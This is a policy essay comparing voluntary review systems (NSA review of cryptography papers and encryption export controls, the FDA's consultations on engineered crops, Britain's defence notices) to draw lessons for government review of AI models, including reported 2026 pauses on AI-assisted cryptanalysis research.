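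The New York Times reported the story in August under the headline "Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections". George Davida told the newspaper that the NSA "has bullied the academic community", according to MDWiki's article on him. Merkle presented the work openly at a conference the following year.

Nobody had broken the rules of the voluntary system. Xerox had consulted the NSA and followed its advice, and Gilmore had made no promise to anyone. The system worked only if everyone with a copy agreed to keep it secret, so Xerox's cooperation was no longer useful to the NSA after Gilmore's post. Publication also let other cryptographers examine Merkle's ciphers, which secrecy would have prevented. In 1991 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack on one of them, so people who might have relied on it learned of the weakness.

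### Export controls on encryption products

The government kept much more control over products than over papers. American law classed most encryption products as munitions, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell them abroad, and the NSA advised on applications. Officials usually allowed exports of mass-market software only if the encryption was weak.

The strength of a well-designed cipher depends on the length of its key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and an attacker trying them one by one will, on average, find the right one after trying half. The usual export limit in the early 1990s was 40 bits, or about 1.1 trillion keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations to break a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as much work, but by 1998 a machine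 costing less than $250,000 could find one in under three days.

| Date | Main change in the rules |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Quick approval for mass-market software with 40-bit keys |
| December 1996 | Most products move from State to Commerce; 56-bit exports allowed for companies that promise to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys |
| December 1998 | 56-bit products allowed to most countries after one technical review |
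| January 2000 | Retail products of any key length allowed to most countries after one review; public source code allowed after notification |

The move to Commerce did not immediately make exports easier. Phil Karn, an engineer at Qualcomm, told Congress that one of the company's applications had been at the State Department for 42 days when the new rules came out. State returned it without a decision, and Commerce took another 42 days to approve it. The *1997 Congressional Hearings* also record Karn's complaint that exporting a floppy disk of encryption code could still lead to jail. The State Department had earlier told him that anyone could export a textbook with cipher programs printed in it, but a disk of the same programs needed a licence.

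In 1993 the Clinton administration also tried to make strong encryption acceptable by proposing the Clipper chip, an encryption device to which government agencies would hold spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the design, and the administration eventually gave up the plan, as Castro (2026) recounts in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*.

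### Foreign availability

American software companies argued that customers who couldn't buy strong encryption from them would buy it from foreign suppliers. This is the principle of foreign availability, which holds that restricting an export achieves little if buyers can get a comparable product from another country. Surveys supported the companies' argument. Researchers counted 656 foreign encryption products in December 1997 and 805, from 35 countries, by June 1999.

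Such counts include products of very different quality, and only 167 of the 805 used one of the strong ciphers on the researchers' list. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), requested by Congress, distinguished between separate encryption products and software with encryption built in. Foreign companies sold plenty of separate products but had fewer rivals to the leading American office and email programs. Most users bought those programs for other features, and built-in encryption would have protected their messages with no extra effort. The controls therefore still kept strong encryption out of many people's hands. They also weakened security in the United States, because companies often sold the same limited version at home rather than maintain two.

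The committee recommended loosening the controls in stages but not abolishing them. It wanted 56-bit products to be easy to export, partly because foreign companies would otherwise meet the demand and the United States would lose sales and influence over the technology. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* quotes the committee's conclusion that arms-control law "is not adequate to support the information security requirements of an information society".

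President Clinton rejected foreign availability as a legal test. In the November 1996 order that moved encryption export controls to the Commerce Department, he declared that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the government could not let a court examine the question without exposing secrets. An honest comparison would have had to consider which foreign products the NSA could already break. The AI review has the same problem, because officials who find that an open-weight model matches a closed one on the NSA's classified benchmark may be unable to show developers the evidence.

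### The Bernstein case and the source-code rule

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher called Snuffle along with its human-readable source code. The State Department told him that this required a licence, and he sued in 1995. The government replied that the case concerned "the conduct of exporting a functioning defense article" rather than speech, according to the legal column CyberLaw.

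Federal judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in Bernstein in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. An appeals court panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but the full court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case. The government then changed its rules and the court never decided the case, so Bernstein left no binding precedent for AI developers. The panel had also stressed that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and it is harder to argue that people use model weights this way.

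Officials at first tried to approve exports in advance, but the January 2000 rule let anyone export publicly available encryption source code without a licence or a review. The exporter only had to email the government a copy or the web address by the time of publication, and could not knowingly send the code to a few countries such as Iran. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped the notice requirement for code that uses standard methods.

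### Why the controls weakened

Free-speech law explains why the review of papers was voluntary. The Justice Department had reached its view of publications by 1980, before the study group made its proposal, so the NSA had no legal threat to use against authors who ignored it. Free-speech law mattered less for products. Most companies sold finished programs, which have a weaker claim to be speech than source code does, and the government loosened the rules for those too. Bernstein's partial victories probably had the most influence on the exception for public source code, which came eight months after the panel's decision.

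The companies' best argument was that foreign encryption products were already available, but hundreds of these had been on sale for years before the government relaxed its export controls. The biggest change in the late 1990s was commercial demand. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption to take payments, and software companies could point to customers they were losing. By 1999 more than 250 members of the House, a majority, had sponsored a bill to remove most of the controls, a level of support the academics of 1977 never had.

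The internet made the remaining controls harder to enforce. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. The federal government investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. The next year, supporters got around the software rules by exporting a later version's source code in printed books and scanning them overseas. The controls still had some effect, because most people never installed PGP, and the companies that made popular browsers and email programs followed the export rules until 2000.

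Cryptographers also had reason to distrust the agency that wanted to review their papers. Castro recalls that leaks in 2013 exposed the NSA's secret efforts to weaken encryption, including its influence over a federal key-generation standard that NIST later withdrew. Because the NSA both protects codes and breaks them, it may want to exploit a flaw that a researcher wants fixed.

### AI code-breaking in 2026

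Reuters reported on 6 December 2026, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA was considering new limits on AI research into code-breaking (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The agency was weighing whether to require "a first look" at any significant findings. It was also considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, and limits on customers' ability to use commercial models to find weaknesses in ciphers. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or who would enforce them.

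The sources also told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic had stopped in October and Google in November. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had told the agency they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" before release, but does not name them or explain why.

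Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed part of this account in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. The companies are withholding their methods and moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers and does not share these weaknesses. The statement does not mention a pause. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

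These requests go further than the 1981 review, in which the NSA commented on finished papers and authors remained free to publish. In 2026 the NSA reportedly asked companies to stop the research itself. It also has fewer people to persuade, because three companies run the strongest American models. Companies that need the government's goodwill have more to lose by refusing than a tenured professor does.

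Withholding a weakness can also do more good than withholding a cipher, because a foreign customer who couldn't buy an American company's cipher could buy another. Banks and governments that already use a weak code need time to replace it, and they are safer if attackers learn how to break it later. The benefit depends on a warning, and the NSA issued one on 2 December, sooner than the companies had expected. Without such warnings, letting the NSA review papers first could leave the public relying on codes that the agency knows how to break.

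Foreign availability limits how long this can work. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that Chinese models were only 90 days behind by some estimates. If those estimates also hold for this kind of mathematics, the pause has used up about two thirds of the lead. The lead may be longer, because the companies made their discoveries with unreleased models.

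Anthropic already forbids customers to use its model Claude to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems the cryptography depends on. The company expects the change to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models but admits that it may block harmless work, including some number theory. Grubbs (2026) warns in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that such limits could stifle independent research and hinder the engineers who must replace the weak codes. Cryptographers are a tiny share of Anthropic's customers, so the block could affect many of them even if that estimate is right. Both they and attackers could instead download an open-weight model, which the American framework exempts from review.

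On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was working with the companies to protect them from foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). The agency did not say whether it had asked them to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

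## The FDA's voluntary consultation on genetically engineered foods

Voluntary review has lasted much longer in food than it did in cryptography. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) completed its first consultation on a genetically engineered crop in 1994 and still runs the programme. No law requires developers to take part, but nearly all of them do.

### The 1992 policy

Genetic engineers can add a gene, often from another species, to a plant so that it resists insects or survives a weedkiller. By 1992 companies had more than 30 such crops in field trials, and Calgene's slow-ripening Flavr Savr tomato was close to sale. Companies wanted to know whether they would need permission to sell these foods. The FDA answered that May in its *Statement of Policy* (1992).

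American law lets producers sell a new variety of apple or corn without approval. They must make sure the food is safe, and the FDA can take legal action if unsafe food goes on sale. The FDA's policy applied the same approach to engineered crops, because the agency thought a food's characteristics mattered more than the method of breeding. The exception was added substances that experts do not generally recognise as safe, which the law treats as food additives and which need FDA approval before sale. The FDA expected few engineered plants to need approval, because most would contain only proteins, fats and carbohydrates much like those already in food.

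The food biotechnology industry had asked for "strong but appropriate oversight" to give the public confidence in the new foods. The policy therefore invited developers to consult the FDA before selling these foods.

### From the first meeting to the final letter

Under guidance from the FDA (1997), a developer can meet officials while it is still working on the plant to learn what evidence they will want. Once the developer thinks it has enough evidence, it sends the FDA a summary of its own safety assessment. The summary covers where the new gene came from, what it does, how much new protein ends up in the food, and whether that protein could be toxic or cause allergies. It also compares the food's nutrients and natural toxins with those of ordinary varieties. The FDA estimates that a submission takes about 150 hours to prepare.

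A team that usually includes a molecular biologist, a chemist, a toxicologist and a nutritionist reads the summary. The team should decide within about four weeks whether anything is missing, and it can then question the company or meet its scientists. When the team is satisfied, the agency writes a memo for its files, sends the developer a letter and adds the crop to a public list.

In the letter, the FDA says it has no further questions about the developer's assessment and reminds the developer of its legal responsibility for the food's safety, but it does not approve the food. The agency's scientists look for unresolved problems that would lead it to take legal action if the food went on sale. They do not conduct a full scientific review of the data. CAISI, by contrast, runs its own tests on AI models.

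### How many consultations, and how long they take

File numbers in the FDA's *Recently Published Biotechnology Consultations* had reached 202 by June 2025, with a letter about insect-resistant cotton. The list skips some numbers, so the total number of consultations may be a little lower. The American Seed Trade Association's *Navigating FDA Pre-Market Meetings* (2025) gives a total of about 200.

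The best figures on how long consultations took come from *Withering on the Vine* (Jaffe 2005), a study for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group. Jaffe used FDA records to time 62 consultations between 1995 and 2004, from the formal submission to the FDA's letter. They took 8.2 months on average, with a range of one to 35 months. Consultations slowed even though there were fewer of them. The FDA completed 47 in the first five years, in an average of 6.4 months, and 15 in the next five, in an average of 13.9 months. Jaffe found nothing new about the later crops that would explain the delay. For example, five of the 15 contained a Monsanto gene for weedkiller resistance that the agency had already reviewed in other crops in 1995.

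These figures leave out the early discussions. *Genetically Modified Foods* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported that FDA officials said the whole process took 18 months to three years. More recently, the Breakthrough Institute's *FDA Under Trump Should Continue Streamlining Regulations for New Plant Varieties* found that reviews often take more than a year.

Jaffe knew of no company that had bypassed the process. In the early 2000s, the FDA also believed that developers had consulted it about every engineered food on the market. The American Seed Trade Association said later that it believes "nearly all" commercial food crops with genes from other species have been through a consultation, but it did not name an exception.

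The FDA might not know about a food if the developer did not consult it. However, developers also needed clearance from the Department of Agriculture (USDA) to grow an engineered crop without restrictions, and USDA's decisions were public, so a developer that skipped the FDA would have been fairly easy to notice.

An engineered corn called StarLink got into human food without clearance for that use, although its developer had gone through government review. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved StarLink only for animal feed and other non-food uses, mainly because its added protein resisted digestion, as many food allergens do. StarLink then got mixed with corn meant for people. Nobody has shown that the protein caused an allergic reaction.

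### Why nearly every developer takes part

If a developer skips the consultation, the FDA can still take legal action if it later decides that the food is unsafe or contains an unapproved additive. By then, the company may have already paid for seed production and marketing. Consulting first lets the company learn of an objection while the problem is still cheap to fix.

Consulting also adds little to the work that developers must do anyway. In compulsory reviews, USDA assesses the risk to other plants and the EPA assesses any pesticide that the plant produces. Breakthrough Institute's *USDA Regulations Stifle Innovation* found that USDA took an average of 600 days, or about 20 months, to complete each of 30 petitions between 2015 and 2025. A 14-month FDA consultation that runs at the same time would not delay the launch. A closed AI model has no compulsory American review alongside the voluntary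 one, so a 30-day wait can delay its release by the full 30 days.

Developers also need to satisfy their buyers. *Regulatory approaches for genome edited agricultural plants in select countries and jurisdictions* reports that traders, shippers and food companies may refuse to handle a crop until its developer has consulted the FDA. GAO found that the FDA's letter generally helps companies market their products. Grain from many farms is stored and shipped together, so one doubtful variety can cause trouble for people who didn't grow it.

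Exports make buyers even more careful. Many countries run their own approval systems for engineered crops and can reject a shipment containing an unapproved one. NSCEB's *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation* (2026), a paper by the staff of a congressional commission on biotechnology, reports that American farmers often cannot plant a new crop until important trading partners have approved it. The FDA's letter does not replace those approvals, but the agency has a good reputation abroad, and the seed association thinks dealing with it gives a product some international credibility.

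Liability gives developers another reason to consult. Cochran writes in *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* that a developer that completes the process can show that it met the "prevailing standard of care". If someone sued over an allergic reaction, the company could use the FDA's letter in its defence. Without a letter, it would have to explain why it had not done what all its competitors did.

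Most developers face all these pressures at once, so it is hard to tell which matters most. Together they have made it risky to refuse a consultation and easy to take part in one. BIO (2017), the industry's trade association, told the FDA that its members did not find the requests for information unduly burdensome.

### Data chosen by the developer

The developer designs the safety tests, runs or commissions them, and decides how to summarise the results. A large biotechnology company told GAO that the FDA had read its summaries, and sometimes its fuller analyses, but never the raw data. FDA officials thought routine checks were unnecessary, partly because a company that deliberately submitted false data could face criminal penalties. They also said that most requests for access to the files came from competitors, who would be quick to spot a mistake, but the competitors did not get the raw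 data either.

GAO recommended that the FDA check raw data at random. It also recommended that the FDA explain its conclusions better, because the agency's memos on the 50 foods it had evaluated by April 2002 did not make its scientific reasoning clear. The FDA agreed with both recommendations.

The next year, Gurian-Sherman, a former EPA scientist, published a harsher assessment, *Holes in the Biotech Safety Net*, also for the Center for Science in the Public Interest. It examined 14 of the 53 consultations the FDA had completed by 2001. The agency had asked for more information in six of them, and in three of those six, all concerning insect-resistant corn, the developer did not provide it.

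| Corn | What the FDA wanted | The developer's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MON 809 | Nutrient data on the leaves and stalks that cattle eat | It had no such data | The FDA had no further questions about the grain, but did not extend this to the leaves and stalks |
| Event 176 | The same kind of data | It supplied protein figures and argued that normal growth implied normal nutrition | The FDA completed the review but still thought more data would strengthen it |
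| Cry1F corn | The highest and lowest values for each nutrient, as well as averages | It replied that these would not be useful | The FDA completed the review without them |

These refusals seem to contradict FDA officials' statement to GAO that companies had always supplied the data the agency needed. The two accounts may differ over which data the agency needed. The FDA had told one developer that more data would be "helpful" and another that its data "could be improved", which a company could take as advice. All three disputes were about nutrition, mostly that of cattle, and six cases are too few to estimate a general rate of refusal. Even so, the agency clearly wanted the information and could not require it unless it treated the crop as a food additive.

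The MON 809 case also shows that, without such a power, the FDA could still penalise a developer by limiting what its letter covered. This would matter to the developer only if its customers cared about what the letter left out.

The FDA's questions sometimes produced important information. In one case described by GAO, a company assumed it had transferred only a certain piece of DNA into a tomato. The FDA asked for proof, and the company's tests revealed extra DNA, which led to a more thorough safety analysis.

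In other cases the reviewers missed obvious problems. One developer put a gene from a virus into tomatoes and cantaloupes. It argued that the resulting protein was safe because people were already exposed to the virus in their intestines and drinking water. Gurian-Sherman found no mention of the virus or the protein in either place in the papers the company cited. Another paper in the company's submission reported that treated drinking water contained no detectable viruses of this general type. The public files contain no sign that the FDA noticed these problems.

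Better checking would not have solved every problem, because the science had gaps. Pelletier (2005), in *Science, Law, and Politics in the Food and Drug Administration's Genetically Engineered*, points out that nobody knew in 1992 whether genetic engineering caused more unintended changes than ordinary breeding. The FDA also could not identify methods that developers could use to screen for unexpected allergens and toxins, so a developer could answer every question honestly and still miss a hazard.

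Despite these weaknesses, Gurian-Sherman thought the engineered crops on sale appeared safe, and the experts GAO consulted considered the usual tests adequate. Three decades of use without known harm are better evidence that the crops are safe than that the consultation works, since an ineffective consultation would have left much the same record if few of the crops were ever dangerous.

### The court case and the proposed notice rule

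The Alliance for Bio-Integrity, a campaign group, challenged the 1992 policy in federal court. The case made public about 44,000 pages of internal FDA documents, some of which showed disagreement among the agency's scientists. GMWatch's *FDA critics cite food safety concerns* (2005) describes a 1993 memo about rats fed Flavr Savr tomatoes. Four of 20 females developed stomach lesions, compared with none in a group fed ordinary tomatoes. James Maryanski, an FDA official who had worked on the policy, replied that critical memos were a very small part of the documents.

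In September 2000 the judge upheld the policy. She acknowledged considerable scientific disagreement but ruled that the FDA could reasonably presume that these foods were generally safe. She also found that the policy was not a binding rule, so the agency had not needed to follow the formal public-comment procedure for such rules. The policy therefore survived in court partly because it placed no new duty on developers. The campaigners appealed but later dropped the appeal.

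The FDA soon tried to make part of the system compulsory. Its *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* (2001) would have required developers to send the agency their data at least 120 days before selling an engineered food, though they would still not have needed approval. The agency would also have announced each submission when it arrived rather than after the review. It hoped to answer complaints about secrecy and prepare for more complicated crops.

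The biotechnology industry welcomed the proposal as a way to maintain consumer confidence, according to a statement published by Just Food. CEI, a free-market think tank, opposed it, arguing that brand reputation and the fear of lawsuits already gave companies good reasons to sell safe food. It also objected to singling out engineered plants when any breeding method can have unexpected effects.

By May 2002 the rule had stalled, and consumer and environmental groups were asking the government to finish it. The FDA told GAO it might do so as early as fiscal year 2003, but it never did. Meanwhile, one reason for the rule had weakened, because the agency had predicted about 20 submissions a year but completed an average of only three consultations a year from 2000 to 2004, and Jaffe found no new kind of trait among them.

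The rule would probably have changed participation very little, because developers were already consulting the FDA voluntarily, but it would have given the public earlier access to the data. Gurian-Sherman warned that the review would be just as inadequate if it became mandatory, and wanted Congress to let the FDA demand data and require its approval before the foods were sold.

### Genome-edited plants

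Genome editing lets a breeder change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, often without leaving DNA from another species. The FDA completed its first consultation on a genome-edited plant in February 2019, according to its *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties*. The plant was a soybean with more oleic acid, a fatty acid found in olive oil.

In February 2024 the FDA issued guidance with two voluntary routes for genome-edited plants. The agency recommends a full consultation if the plant gains new genes, or if the change could create an allergen, noticeably raise the level of a toxin, alter the food's nutritional value or change how people use the plant. Developers of other edited plants can have a simpler "premarket meeting".

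The meeting usually lasts 90 minutes, and the American Seed Trade Association reports that developers have not had to produce new data for it. Developers present slides and answer questions. The FDA lists the product on its website about three to six months later but sends no formal letter. Developers must leave confidential information out of the slides they send because the agency has no secure way to receive it for these meetings.

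The first meeting, on 1 August 2024, was about milder-tasting mustard greens, according to the FDA's *Premarket Meetings Regarding Food from Genome Edited Plants*. The Breakthrough Institute later counted six products that had used this route and thought it was helping smaller developers.

The full consultation is still legally voluntary, but developers told staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) that it had become a "de facto requirement". In January 2026, NSCEB proposed that Congress limit the consultation to plants with plausible food safety risks, such as meaningful changes in nutrients or toxins. The staff wanted regulators to spend less time on familiar traits and more on new ones.

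### Seeds compared with model weights

The FDA's programme is encouraging for voluntary review of closed AI models, but much less so for open-weight ones. A consultation protects the people who eat a particular food. If one company's corn contains an allergen, keeping it off the market helps them even when shops are full of other corn. Fixing a fault in an AI model before release works in a similar way. But AI reviewers may also need to keep a useful ability away from people who want to misuse it, which the FDA never has to do.

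Plant breeders can also tolerate a slow review. Some new varieties spend five to ten years in field trials, so another eight months adds little, especially if USDA is still working on its own review. In AI, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed in hacking by four to seven months, and a review as long as the average FDA consultation from 1995 to 2004 would outlast that gap.

The FDA can also correct a mistake after a food goes on sale, whereas a government cannot do the same once a model's weights are published. The agency can act to remove food from warehouses and shops, and a company can stop selling the seed before the next planting season.

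The biggest difference is in the pressure from buyers. A seed company earns nothing unless farmers plant its crop, and farmers need someone to buy the harvest, so any of these buyers can insist on the FDA's letter. A developer that posts a model's weights can reach millions of users without a distributor, and most of them pay it nothing. Some business customers might still want a government letter to protect themselves from a faulty product, but their demand would not stop a criminal from downloading a model without one.

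## Britain's defence notices to the press

Britain's defence notice system has run for more than a century. Editors can ask a security adviser about a story before they publish it, then decide for themselves whether to follow the advice. Foreign newspapers and websites have repeatedly published what British editors were holding back.

### A committee of officials and editors

In 1908 newspaper owners opposed a bill to restrict the publication of unauthorised military information. In 1912 the Admiralty and the War Office negotiated a voluntary arrangement with them, and a joint committee of officials and press representatives began sending editors confidential requests, known as "D-notices". The committee has been called the Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) Committee since 2015.

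The DSMA Committee once issued notices about particular secrets, but in 1971 it replaced them with standing notices, which give general guidance. The five current *Standing notices* cover military operations, weapons, the methods of special forces and intelligence agencies, sensitive sites, and the personal details of people in sensitive jobs. They do not apply to information that is already widely available.

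According to the DSMA Committee's *How the system works*, a senior Ministry of Defence official chairs the committee. Four government departments have one member each, while newspapers, broadcasters, news agencies and publishers nominate 17. The media members choose the vice-chair and must consent before officials can issue a notice. The ministry pays the secretary, but the secretary works for both sides, and the vice-chair has a say in the appointment.

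The two sides are not equal, since the government pays for the system and chairs the committee. An independent review in 2015 recommended an independent chair. The government refused because it thought this might turn an advisory committee into an arbitration body, according to the DSMA Committee's *What were the recommendations of the DPBAC and DA-Notice Review?*.

The committee's media members have helped to protect the secretary's independence. In 2013 the ministry explored closer ties between the secretary's office and its press office. The secretary warned that this could compromise the confidentiality the system relies on, and the media members called it a dangerous development. Staff of the American AI testing centre have no comparable committee to object as they move closer to the White House.

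### The law behind the advice

The notices have no legal force, but the law separately restricts what journalists can publish. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a journalist who publishes certain information leaked by an official can go to prison for up to two years if the disclosure is damaging and the journalist had reason to know it would be. The National Security Act 2023 replaced the older Official Secrets Acts, which dealt mainly with spying. The government can also ask a court for an injunction.

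Rejecting the secretary's advice is not itself illegal, and accepting it gives an editor no immunity. If an editor deliberately publishes something harmful, the secretary takes no further action. A government department may call the police or go to court, but not at the secretary's request, according to the DSMA Committee's *If an editor does publish/broadcast something which is damaging to national security*.

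Editors need this separation because they have to reveal an unpublished story to get advice on it. Geoffrey Dodds, a retired brigadier and the current secretary, told Allison that if he could impose any sanction, "no member of the media would speak to me" (*How the DSMA balances security and privacy with press freedom*).

The government sometimes seeks a court order as well as relying on advice. After it accidentally released the personal details of a large number of Afghans who were seeking its help, a journalist found out and accepted the secretary's advice not to publish. That agreement could not bind others who learned of the leak, and the government still applied for an injunction. The judge granted a "super-injunction", which also forbids anyone to report that the order exists. In the DSMA Committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2025), the acting chairman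 defended this course because so many lives were potentially at risk.

### A request for advice

A newsroom with a sensitive story contacts the secretary or one of two deputies, who take turns so that someone is always available. Whoever is on duty compares the story with the standing notices, consults officials if necessary and suggests what to leave out. Officials can also start the process if they hear that a journalist or film-maker is working on something sensitive.

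The DSMA Committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2026) describe a typical case. A defence editor drafted an article about the American operation to seize Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. The draft said that British special forces had been involved and that American support aircraft had landed at RAF Fairford, an airbase in England. The adviser did not object to the report about the aircraft but advised against speculating about British special forces.

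The advice often concerns only a few details. After protesters broke into RAF Brize Norton in June 2025, journalists photographed weak points around the edges of military airfields. Their article left out the airfields' names and locations and the vulnerable sections of the images. Anyone could find many of these places on Google Earth, but a published list would have saved an attacker the search.

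The process fails when officials won't explain what worries them. One department feared that a documentary about the 2018 Salisbury poisonings would reveal classified decontamination techniques, but considered the matter too sensitive to discuss with the secretary, who therefore could not advise the producers. The footage turned out to have been on the internet for years, and Channel 4 broadcast the film.

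Books take longer to review than news stories. The target for clearing a manuscript is seven weeks, but in 2025 the committee heard about one that had taken far longer because of what officials called real security issues.

### Use and compliance

The secretary's office handled between 109 and 138 enquiries in each half-year from mid-2013 to spring 2015, and now handles about half as many. The DSMA Committee's summaries (2024, 2025, 2026) show who made the requests.

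| Period | Requests | From the media | From officials | From the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to October 2024 | 54 | 24 | 22 | 8 |
| April to October 2025 | 59 | 21 | 27 | 11 |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | 52 | 19 | 17 | 16 |

Many of these enquiries are questions about the system itself. Excluding those, there were 74 in the half-year to May 2015 and 38 in the half-year to April 2026. The media members were surprised that the latest figure was so low. British forces may have been doing fewer newsworthy things, or editors may have been asking less often.

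The summaries give the number of requests but not how often editors followed the advice. The best evidence on that comes from *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2015), published by the DPBAC, as the committee was then called. The office had received 27 requests about special forces, on subjects such as hostage rescue and operations against Islamic State. Editors and authors accepted the advice in every case the secretary listed, though often after long negotiation. As with the NSA's review of cryptography papers, these figures leave out people who never asked for advice.

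### *Spycatcher* and publication abroad

Peter Wright, a retired officer of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, described its secret work in his memoir *Spycatcher*. After The Observer and The Guardian reported some of Wright's allegations in June 1986, the government obtained injunctions to stop them publishing more. These were court orders to protect confidential information, not defence notices.

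The Sunday Times printed an extract on 12 July 1987, two days before the book came out in the United States. The government obtained an injunction against that newspaper too, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed all the orders on 30 July. British newspapers could not freely report on the book for 15 months, until the orders ended on 13 October 1988 (Hansard, 1991), although it was on sale in American shops.

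The House of Lords lifted the injunctions after a full trial and appeals. In *A.-G. v. Guardian Newspapers (No. 2)* (1990), Lord Keith reasoned that a government must show that publication would harm the public interest. The courts would have stopped Wright from publishing the book first in Britain, but hostile intelligence services could now read it, so British newspapers would tell them nothing new. The government argued that publication in Britain would also damage morale in the security services and might encourage Wright to disclose more. Keith was not persuaded that this would add to the harm already done, and stressed that he was not relying on freedom of the press.

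The Sunday Times still had to give up its profits from the first extract. It had argued that American publication was imminent, but Keith replied that one person's coming breach of confidence does not excuse another's. Otherwise, two people who shared a secret could free themselves from their duty by agreeing to publish it. An AI developer makes a similar argument when it defends a release by pointing to a rival's expected model, although it owes no such duty of confidence.

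Keith also accepted that publication at home can sometimes do new harm. For example, if a doctor revealed an English pop group's illnesses in an American newspaper, a British report would reach people who cared much more. The Foreign Office used similar reasoning in 2014 about British hostages held by Islamic State. According to the DPBAC's *Amended Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2014), the Foreign Office asked British media to withhold names that had already appeared abroad, because publishing them in Britain would start a search for details about the families. A downloadable AI model is more like *Spycatcher*, since the people a government worries about can get it from anywhere.

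In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* on whether the temporary injunctions had violated freedom of expression. By 14 votes to 10, the judges found no violation up to 30 July 1987, because the government had a case to argue at trial and publication before the trial would have destroyed the confidentiality it was trying to protect. They unanimously found a violation after that date, because the book was no longer secret. The government still wanted to protect MI5's reputation and discourage other officers from writing memoirs, but the court did not think this justified keeping the news from the public. It also warned that news loses its value quickly, so courts must examine even short delays carefully. A partial dissent called the split result somewhat inconsistent, since the newspapers had faced essentially the same restrictions throughout.

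### The 2008 blackout

In December 2007, Prince Harry joined British troops fighting in Afghanistan. The Ministry of Defence feared that publicity would make him and the soldiers around him targets. British editors agreed to keep the deployment secret until it ended, in return for interviews and film they could use later. This was a special agreement between the ministry and the media, not a defence notice.

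An Australian magazine, New Idea, reported the deployment in January 2008, but few people noticed and the blackout continued. On 28 February the Drudge Report, a popular American website, published the story. British media followed within hours, and the ministry brought Harry home after about ten weeks in Afghanistan.

The amount of attention therefore mattered more than the date of the first leak. The DSMA Committee now considers attention when it judges whether information is "widely available". Its *About the system* lists relevant factors, including publication by major news organisations, distribution by international agencies and prominence on search engines. When American media publish the personal details of special forces soldiers, Dodds can no longer advise British editors to withhold them.

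### Snowden and the technology companies

In June 2013 The Guardian began publishing secret documents taken by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, without first asking the DPBAC for advice. As a member of a newspaper association, it was obliged to ask for advice but not to follow it, according to the DPBAC's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2013). The editor had feared that sharing the story might lead to an injunction. According to the minutes, the advice might not have kept the information secret anyway, because The New York Times was publishing the same details.

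The government also used more direct pressure. Kirka (2013) reported in *UK govt ordered official to stem Guardian leaks* that ministers had the country's top civil servant ask The Guardian to destroy the data. British agents watched as the newspaper's hard drives were destroyed, but copies of the data remained abroad.

The secretary's advice had more effect. In late July, The Guardian began asking for it and agreed to leave out some highly sensitive details. The newspaper was coordinating its stories with foreign partners, so it passed the advice on to The New York Times and others. According to the DPBAC's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2014), this helped guide what they published. That is the committee's own assessment, but the advice did reach an American newspaper, over which a British injunction would have had no force. In 2014 The Guardian's deputy editor joined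 the committee.

The affair also contributed to the independent review of 2014–15, which endorsed a voluntary system and recommended adding members from digital media and the intelligence agencies. The social media companies still did not join. Dodds approached several, and their staff understood the purpose of the notices, but the idea made little progress with their managers. The companies say they do not edit what users post. Mastodon, a social network that runs on many independent servers, has no head office for the secretary to call.

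### How the system lasted

Even after one secret had been published abroad, editors still needed advice about later ones. Journalists often cannot tell which details in a story would endanger someone, but the secretary can ask officials who know. Asking for advice is also much quicker and cheaper than going to court.

Editors can accept the notices more easily because they cover only details such as a spy's name or a special forces method, and leave the press free to criticise defence policy. The committee's media members can also block a notice they consider too restrictive.

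Newspapers' freedom to refuse advice has kept disagreements from becoming crises. The Sunday Telegraph rejected advice not to name Danny Nightingale, a special forces sergeant tried for illegally keeping a weapon and ammunition. It argued that naming him was in the public interest and that he did not object. The committee considered changing the notice but did not, and the secretary concluded that editors should decide what was in the public interest.

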